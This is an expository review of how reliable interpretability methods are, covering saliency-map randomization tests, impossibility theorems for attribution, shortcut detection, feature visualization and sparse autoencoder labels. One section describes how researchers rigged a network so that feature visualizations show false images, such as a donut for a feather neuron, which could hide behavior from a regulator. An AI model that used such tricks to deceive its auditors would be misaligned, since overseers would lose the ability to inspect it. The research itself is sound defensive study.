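The maps from every method Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least a little when the weights were randomized, so every method passed if passing only requires the map to respond to the weights. All of them also scored poorly in absolute terms. The test is therefore useful mainly when a method fails it. A map that barely changes is no evidence about what the network learned, at least for that picture and network, but a map that changes a lot may just be noisy. Binder and colleagues likewise accept the test as a yes-or-no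 check but not as a way to rank methods.

A saliency method can also be modified to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient × input by comparing the gradients of different classes at each pixel and setting those that lose the comparison to zero. This may improve the map, but passing the test is not enough to show that it does.

### A proof about local questions

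Even a map that depends on everything the network learned may not answer someone's question about the network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values for the inputs add up to the difference between the score and the average score at a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate terms for each input, an input's value depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the inputs.

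Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income alone, in thousands of dollars, and the baseline is an income of 0 with a score of 0. In one version, the score rises steadily with income, passing 5 at an income of 50. In another, it climbs to 8 at an income of 40 and then falls, passing 5 at 50. For an applicant who earns 50, a complete method must assign income a value of 5 in both cases, even though a raise would increase the applicant's score in the first version and lower it in the second.

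Bilodeau and colleagues' general result is that for any behavior near the input and any value a method might assign, some model behaves that way and receives that value. Someone with only the map therefore can't be sure of judging the model's behavior better than a coin toss would. In the terms used for radiologists, the map's guaranteed hit rate is no higher than its false-alarm rate, so its guaranteed likelihood ratio is at most 1.

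The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to vary freely away from the input, as neural networks are. It also requires a baseline that includes points outside the neighborhood in question, and a black image usually meets this condition because it is far from any photograph. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where most methods give the right answer, or to the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also describes only the worst case, and trained networks might have extra structure that makes the maps informative in practice.

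To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the maps to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and other simple methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, however, and a person looking at a heat map is more likely to ask about a whole region. (The theorem extends to groups of inputs.)

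An alternative to saliency maps is to change the input and rerun the model many times. For a network whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would show whether it is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, detecting more than 90% of real cases with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it tests the model's sensitivity directly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are correlated. For example, if height in inches and height in centimeters are both inputs, equally good models may rely on either one.

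### Searching for a hidden shortcut

People often make saliency maps to catch a network using a shortcut, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with known shortcuts to see whether the maps would reveal them. They added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a hand from a child before puberty, and made similar changes to knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as using the shortcut only if adding the tag to other pictures switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time.

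They then gave pictures with the tag to these networks and to normal ones, which ignored it. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
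| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag both when the network uses it and when the network ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better when the network was not using the tag. A test limited to networks that use the tag would miss this, and the maps would seem to work well, with guided backpropagation seeming to work best. A bright patch over a hospital tag is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks.

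The maps were even less useful to someone who did not know what to look for. On pictures without the tag, they showed no clear sign that anything was wrong. When the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight, all the methods did poorly at revealing it, even when the researchers knew about it.

The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Their answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For networks with a shortcut, the median was 4 among people who saw only the network's predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Telling people about possible shortcuts did not change either median. The maps may have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the faulty network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had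 been told about possible shortcuts and saw a chart of how much the network relied on named concepts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of some methods' ability to reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares networks that have the shortcut with networks that don't, which is useful for evaluating a method but not for someone who has only one network to check.

### Locating disease

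Doctors might use a heat map to check that a network has found the disease and not something else. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities, as one might expect, since it works on a coarse grid.

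A map that highlights the wrong region may still be accurate, because the network may have used that region. Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident, which is consistent with some of the errors coming from the network. But a doctor who has only the heat map can't tell whether the map or the network is wrong, and would need to know before deciding whether to trust the diagnosis.

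### A routine check

By 2026 the randomization test had become standard in papers that propose or use saliency methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes it in a reporting checklist as necessary but not sufficient. *READ* (2026), which deals with video, reports that randomizing the weights substantially changed the maps of every method it compared. This result rules out one serious failure but does little to help a reader choose among the methods.

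Researchers have taken up some of the criticisms. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, though it still measures similarity by SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomization, even though the rank correlation had turned negative and the brightest tenth of the two maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity alone would suggest that the map had failed the test, but smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their bright spots are.

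The test can still change how researchers read their own results. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested saliency maps for a network that recognizes crop diseases from photographs. SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. But after the network's last two stages were randomized, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map comes from the structure of the photograph, and cautions that its higher score should be read with this in mind. Diseased spots often have visible edges, so a method could find them even if the network had learned nothing about disease.

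## Synthetic images of what a neuron responds to

A saliency map concerns a network's output for one photograph. To find out what a neuron responds to in general, researchers use feature visualization, in which a program turns random noise into a picture that strongly activates the neuron. But they have to steer the program away from pictures that still look like noise, and this steering also affects the final picture.

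### From noise to a picture

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed the version that later studies mostly tested. The program calculates the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, much as for a saliency map, but uses it to change the picture. It adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their images. They usually maximized the average activation of a channel, which is the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the picture.

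*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the general formula:

x* = argmax [L(x) − λR(x)]

Here argmax means the picture x that makes the expression in brackets largest. L(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron, or the summed activations of several neurons. R(x) is the penalty, or regularizer, which is high for pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

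A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences in brightness between neighboring pixels. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses it to suppress fine noise when reconstructing pictures from a network's activations. With i and j numbering the rows and columns, it is

R(x) = Σ ( |x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j)| + |x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j)| )

To see what the penalty does, take a row of four pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a neuron with activation

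a = max(0, −2x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.1x₃ + 2x₄)

This neuron mainly detects a dark left end and a bright right end. The best picture depends on λ:

| λ | Best picture | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, the program draws stripes, because even the tiny weights on the middle pixels determine how it draws them. A moderate penalty produces one clean edge and barely lowers the activation. A heavy penalty removes the edge, which is the main feature the neuron detects.

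### What the penalty contributes

In a real network, maximizing only the neuron's activation produces a picture full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns. Olah and colleagues trace these patterns partly to layers that skip positions as they scan the picture, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. If the program runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects will usually appear, but the fine patterns still dominate.

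Researchers have several ways to suppress high-frequency noise in these images. They can penalize fine detail or blur the image at each step, though this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also use a learned prior, such as a second network trained to generate realistic images, and search only among the images it can produce. A learned prior gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues warned that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

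Fabian Offert made this a general objection in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017). He called regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it has already expressed the network's internal state in terms of natural images by the time a viewer recognizes, say, an eye. He concluded that people should avoid representing what is inside a model with a single image, and that sets of images are better.

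Offert is right that a picture's legibility comes partly from the penalty, as the four-pixel example shows. But removing the penalty doesn't make the picture more accurate. It produces an input that would never occur, which someone studying how the network handles photographs has good reason to exclude. Offert's main example also suggests that the network contributes a good deal to the picture. Gabriel Goh used a learned prior to visualize a Yahoo network that screens for pornography, and the least pornographic images showed hills and streams. Goh inferred that the training set had probably used such scenes as negative examples, a claim about the network's training rather than the prior.

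Changing the target while keeping the penalty fixed can separate their contributions to the image. Olah and colleagues did something like this with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The images often seemed interpretable too, though less often than those for single neurons. They gave no rates and picked the published examples by hand. Still, the result means that a readable picture is only modest evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the network.

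### Predicting which photograph a neuron prefers

Olah and colleagues also argued for preferring synthetic images to photographs. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, a viewer can't tell whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass. An optimized image should contain grass only if grass raises the activation. If this is right, synthetic images should help people predict how a neuron will respond.

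Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that produced high activation in a channel and nine that produced low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly. The example images were either synthetic or natural photographs, and the natural ones were originally included only as a baseline.

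Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* If synthetic images isolate what activates a channel, people who have seen them should know which part of a photograph matters. The study took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. The participants, 323 crowd workers and the two lead authors, had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

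The table gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the rough likelihood ratio of a participant's answer. When there are two options, an accuracy of p gives a ratio of p / (1 − p).

| Task | Synthetic images | Natural photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, first experiment | 82% (4.6) | 92% (11.5) | near 50% (about 1) |
| Choose a photograph, second experiment | 72% (2.6) | 91% (10) | — |
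| Choose a photograph, one example image | about 65% (1.9) | 73% (2.7) | — |
| Choose where to cover a photograph | 67% (2.0) | about 67% (2.0) | 60% (1.5) |

So the synthetic images contain information, but photographs were more useful in the first task and equally useful in the second. In the covering task, using a simple rule such as keeping the main object visible was enough to score about 63%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the lead authors scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

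Natural examples may have had an unfair advantage, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is fair, but it means the results measure how useful the images are for that purpose. A synthetic image could accurately show what a neuron responds to and still be hard to apply to photographs. The photographs in the first task's questions came from opposite extremes of each channel's activation range, so people would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

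Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and laypeople, or between randomly chosen channels and ones picked by hand for being interpretable. They took the second result to mean that hand-picking is a minor concern. But it came from the experiment with ten people, who did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, so a moderate difference remains possible. Participants also didn't have to say what a channel detects. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised by correct answers and didn't know how participants had reached them.

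### Newer images and the comparison with Einstein

On larger networks, the standard method tends to fill the picture with repeated patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the waves that make up a picture at the same strengths as in a typical photograph and lets the program change only their positions. The paper tested MACO with 191 people, using a task modelled on the earlier experiments.

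*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution of values as those of a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing the neuron's activation. For a neuron inside the network, the references are the patches of photographs most relevant to it, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to that neuron. The resulting images are much easier to recognize. In a test on images generated from ResNet50, a separate model, CLIP, identified the right class for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. VITAL also did better in a study with 58 people.

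Part of that study is circular. Participants rated how well the picture of an inner neuron matched photographs that strongly activate it, but VITAL had steered the picture towards photographs of that kind. When participants described class images in their own words, without seeing a label, their descriptions were also closer to the right class, which is better evidence that the pictures are legible. This doesn't establish whether the pictures are more useful than photographs, which matters because VITAL needs the photographs anyway.

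Methods from 2026 rely even more on learned priors. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed penalties "may introduce external biases" and proposes a method based on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) combine a diffusion model with another generative network to produce realistic preferred images for brain regions or parts of a network, without optimizing each image separately. Both approaches replace a hand-designed penalty with one learned from data, which makes it harder to tell what the penalty contributed.

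The comparison with the portrait of Einstein that microscopists averaged out of noise holds here. If a generator can draw only faces, the search for the image that most activates a neuron will produce a face whatever the neuron detects, just as the alignment program returned its reference image whatever the protein looked like. VITAL's reference photographs raise a similar concern because someone has to choose the collection they come from.

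The comparison fails because the gradient in feature visualization comes from the neuron that researchers want to understand, so a picture that copies structure from the neuron is a success. The noise is only a starting point, whereas the microscopists treated it as data about a protein when the reference supplied all the structure. In MACO, a typical photograph supplies the strengths of the waves, and the gradient determines their positions and so most of the contours. In the Einstein experiment, the positions came from the reference. Changing the neuron changes the synthetic picture, so the picture's likelihood ratio need not be 1.

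### A feather neuron that draws donuts

The gradient can still mislead if it comes from a part of the network that is never used for photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which this happens. They started with Inception-V1, an image classifier, and took one neuron that responds to feathers (F) and another that responds to donuts (D). They wanted a new neuron, A, that would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a donut under feature visualization.

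To do this, they trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is easy, because the synthetic image looks unlike a photograph at every stage from the initial noise to the finished picture. Two further neurons, B and C, act as gates. If k is a large number, the circuit amounts to

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives 8 for the original feather neuron, F, and 1 for the donut neuron, D. E is 1 for the photograph, so B is 0 and C is 8. A is therefore 8, the same as F. When the input is noise, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The program then follows the donut neuron's gradient and draws a donut.

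Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer, so that every neuron displayed another neuron's picture. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make a neuron display the *Mona Lisa* instead by replacing D with a filter that contained the painting.

Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate neurons much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units with a threshold too high for photographs to reach. In one layer of ResNet50, the synthetic images for all 512 neurons then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

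Someone has to alter the network to do this, and Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that will become a realistic threat. They mention a company that wants to hide something from a regulator. If the company could have built such a circuit, the regulator can learn very little from a picture of a donut about how the neuron responds to photographs. Looking at the photographs that activate the neuron most would expose this trick, but other researchers have shown how to manipulate those too.

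### Different routes through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar split in an unaltered network. They made synthetic images for the neurons in the last layer of Inception-V1, where each neuron stands for a known class. If the image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

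Similarity here is the rank correlation between activations in each layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Their scores rose only in the last third.

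This is good evidence that the images reach a high activation by an unusual route, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about what the last neuron detects. A photograph of an airplane also contains sky, a runway and lighting, so an image showing only what is needed to activate the neuron might correlate poorly with it. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level details may differ, but argue that a good visualization should at least match photographs in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues found neurons for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the check for new methods, but note that passing it would not establish that a method is reliable.

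### What the extremes leave open

Even a perfect feature visualization shows only where a neuron's activation is highest and perhaps where it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this guarantees little about the neuron's activation on other pictures. A user who knows both extreme pictures and their activations can guess the midpoint for every other picture and never be wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no rule for using the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any neuron and any rule, there is another neuron with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some picture. Their second theorem is that knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee that a user can tell whether another picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

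The reason is easiest to see with two pixels and two very simple neurons:

f(x) = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂

g(x) = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂

Two functions of two pixels, f and g, both have their maximum when the pixels are white and their minimum when they are black, so their feature visualizations are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. The visualization shows which way to change each pixel, but not how much each one affects the output.

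Of the kinds of function in their main analysis, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input can be predicted exactly from their extremes. If the user knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one picture to the next, the user can tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Usually nobody has such helpful knowledge about a trained network whose input has thousands of pixels.

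The theorems are about guarantees, so the images can still be useful most of the time. Borowski's participants got 82% right, although their photographs came from the extremes, where an image of the maximum should help most. The same reasoning applies to a page of top photographs, which also shows only the high end, so it can't explain why photographs worked better than synthetic images.

### Hypotheses to test by other means

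Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Olah and colleagues had defended it in similar terms, writing that by itself it would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding". In one of their examples, a synthetic image suggested that a neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several different images, and some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a similar color and texture. On this view, a misleading first image matters little as long as someone checks the hypothesis on inputs that the optimizer did not make.

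Neuroscientists have tested hypotheses from similar models on brains. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used models that predict brain activity to make synthetic images, then showed some of the images to people in a scanner and found that they could alter the measured responses. This is a stronger test than a high activation in the model, because the optimizer had no access to the brains. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tests verbal descriptions of what a monkey's visual neurons respond to most strongly. An image generator makes new pictures from each description. If the description is right, the pictures' predicted responses should rank near the top of those for 1.2 million photographs. Randomly selected photographs, adjusted in the same way, serve as a control.

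Researchers can also test the method on a system whose preferences are already known. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied it to a model that predicts brain scans, targeting seven regions that neuroscientists have studied for decades. They avoided learned priors and used the same settings for every region, so differences between the images had to come from the target or the random starting point. Images for the region that responds most to faces contained eyes, noses and jaws. Those for the region that responds most to motion contained streaks, even though the method could produce only still images. Those for the region that responds most to places contained parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to call scenes.

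The image for the face region raised that region's predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, so it is an exaggerated trigger rather than a typical face. Bladon and Bent report that every image except the one for visual area V3 activated its target region most. Their table shows a second exception, the image for V2, which activated V1 (0.158) more than V2 (0.138).

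Bladon and Bent also judged the pictures themselves, knowing which region each was for. They could have checked whether the faces were really so clear by asking people who didn't know to match the pictures to the regions. The main figure has five pictures per region from different random starts, as Offert recommended. But according to the caption, they replaced one of the five faces with the clearest face their program had ever produced.

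## Top examples for sparse autoencoder features

Borowski's participants learned more about a neuron from photographs that activated it than from synthetic images. Language model researchers make similar displays from text passages. Since 2023, many of these displays have described sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons, although some researchers went back to neurons in 2026.

### Splitting an activation into features

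A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to copy another network's activations, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the copy is

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a fixed direction, f_i is the activation of feature i on this input (never below zero), and b is a constant. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

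‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first part penalizes errors in the copy, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can copy these activations exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, or by setting only the third to 5. The feature activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favors the single feature.

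Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders of many sizes and mostly studied one with 4,096 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both groups hoped that concepts which share neurons would each get their own feature. But the training goal rewards only accurate copying and few active features, so somebody has to look at the features to find out whether they mean anything to a person.

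### What is on a feature's page

Bricken and colleagues made a page for every feature. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and recorded each feature's activation on each token. The page shows the passages where the feature activated most strongly, with the active tokens in color, and a histogram of its activations. It also lists the tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. A person or a language model then reads the passages and writes a label for the feature.

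One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training text. The likelihood ratios in this table are calculated from that figure and the shares in the middle column.

| Activation of the feature | Share of these tokens in Arabic script | Likelihood ratio for Arabic script |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | 25% | about 260 |
| Any level above zero | 81% | about 3,300 |
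| Above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

Someone who saw only the top passages would think the feature responds to almost nothing but Arabic. But three-quarters of the tokens that activate it weakly are not Arabic, though even a weak activation is good evidence of Arabic because the script is so rare. Top passages can also leave out text that the model handles. Across the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, only one example contained Arabic, so a reader of the neurons' pages would have seen almost no sign that the model handles the script.

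Bricken and colleagues state that they cherry-picked this feature and a few others for close study because a simple program can recognize Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. That is a reasonable way to show that such features exist, but it provides no evidence about the other 4,000.

### One neuron with three meanings

The top passages depend on the collection of text they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four collections through BERT. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking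 things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these three collections could have written a confident label that failed on the other two.

To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Some top examples came from neurons and others from random directions. Two people judged each set.

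| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A pattern was about six times as likely in a neuron's top examples as in random sentences, so finding one is fair evidence that the top examples have something in common. But a pattern was just as likely in the top examples for a random direction, so finding one gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the neuron is a more natural unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

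Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. They think the main reason is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are likely to be similar. A different collection fills a different part of the activation space, so its outermost sentences are about something else. Readers also contributed to the illusion, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

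Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, with rising activation in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The study also predates sparse autoencoders for language models, whose features are not arbitrary directions. But a page of top examples from one collection still doesn't show whether a feature has the same meaning in other text.

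### How much the top examples leave out

Even within one collection, the top examples may show little of what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each photograph in a test set. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each activated the neuron.

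| Photographs included | Share of all photographs | Share of the neuron's effect | Effect per photograph, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 5.1 |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 3.1 |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 1.5 |

Each top photograph contributes more to the total effect than an ordinary one, but a popular labelling method used only the top 15, which together accounted for about 0.25% of it. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a label based on its top photographs would leave out the animals.

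These shares may not carry over to sparse autoencoders. A feature is inactive on most inputs, and switching it off there changes nothing, so its effect should be concentrated on fewer inputs. Oikarinen and Weng also counted every change, whether it made the network better or worse, which lets many tiny fluctuations add up. Bricken and colleagues showed that most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text, and in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Their argument is weaker for models with many layers.

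### Random features and a blinded reader

A neuron that responds to several things can look as if it responds to only one when researchers see just its top examples. Bricken and colleagues knew this and thought their own earlier work had relied too much on top examples. For this study, they divided each feature's or neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 intervals from a random set of 162 features and neurons without being told which were which.

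Scores ran from 0 to 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how specific it was, and 3 for whether the unit's effects on the output made sense. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. His interpretations fitted intervals with higher activation better than those with lower activation.

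This is much better evidence about the typical feature than the Arabic example, because nobody picked the features for how they looked. But there was only one reader, so agreement between readers (kappa) can't be calculated. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since neurons are active far more often than features and someone who had worked with both might guess which he was seeing. The result covers only 89% of the 4,096 features, because the researchers left out 168 that were never active and 292 that were active on less than one token in a million.

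### Testing a label on new text

Researchers can also test a label by using it to make predictions. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 49 examples for a feature and had it write an explanation. In a separate session, Claude predicted the feature's activation on 540 tokens of new text from the explanation alone. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activations, and features scored significantly higher than neurons. Claude also used the explanations to predict which tokens a feature would make more likely next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

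Oikarinen and Weng used a similar test for images and argued that one model should write the label and a different one should make the predictions. If the same model did both, it could repeat a misunderstanding or even use a code that only it understands, and a label that would mislead a person could get a high score.

The scores depend heavily on which text the test uses. Half of Claude's test examples came from passages that activated the feature, although a typical feature is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its label matches all of those tokens and 1% of the others. The label has a high likelihood ratio of 100, but in a million tokens it would match 100 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. The feature would be active on only about 1% of the tokens the label matched.

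In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how common they are in ordinary text. Many features' scores then fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed relatively little. They consider the weighted score misleading too, because predicting zero almost everywhere can score well. Still, a label can correctly describe what a feature responds to most strongly and be a poor guide to where the feature activates in ordinary text.

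### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A high score for a label doesn't show that the network learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the null control that Adebayo's group had used on saliency maps. They made randomized copies of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, by replacing the weights with random numbers. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on both the randomized and the original models and randomly sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

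A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used only that label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other passages. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for small models. In another control, the researchers replaced each word in a trained model's input with new random noise every time it appeared. The labels then did little better than guessing, so the scoring method does not produce high scores in every case.

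Bricken and colleagues had come across the same problem in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Features of the shuffled model had a higher median score for predicted activations than those of the trained one. (Heap and colleagues cite this study as one in which automated scores told the two apart, but this was true only of the test on output tokens.)

The labels for the random network describe real patterns. A network with random weights still starts from the same numbers each time the word "span" appears, and turns them into similar activations. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and "responds to 'span'" is then a correct label that is easy to test. Many features of the shuffled model were of this kind. More generally, if an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix of weights gives a sum of a few new directions, so some of the structure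 in the text survives in a network that has learned nothing.

So a good label score is evidence about what a feature responds to, but such a score can be about equally likely whether or not training produced the feature.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point out that the features of trained and random networks differed even where their scores did not. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract things. In random networks it was mostly lower and did not show this rise. But entropy was also high in the control that received noise, so a feature with high entropy may be incoherent rather than abstract. Bricken and colleagues likewise could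 not make sense of the shuffled model's features, except those for single tokens.

Bricken and colleagues have stronger evidence from the model's output that features reflect more than the text. The autoencoder is trained on a layer's activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them, so if a feature that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic characters more likely, the text alone can't explain the match. Switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding features at high values made it generate text that fitted their labels. In the shuffled model, predictions about the output were no better than chance. They also found a very similar Arabic feature in a second model (correlation 0.91), but this is weaker evidence because both models had learned from the same text.

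### Autoencoders that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed all the feature directions at random values. Another did the same to the part that determines which inputs activate a feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

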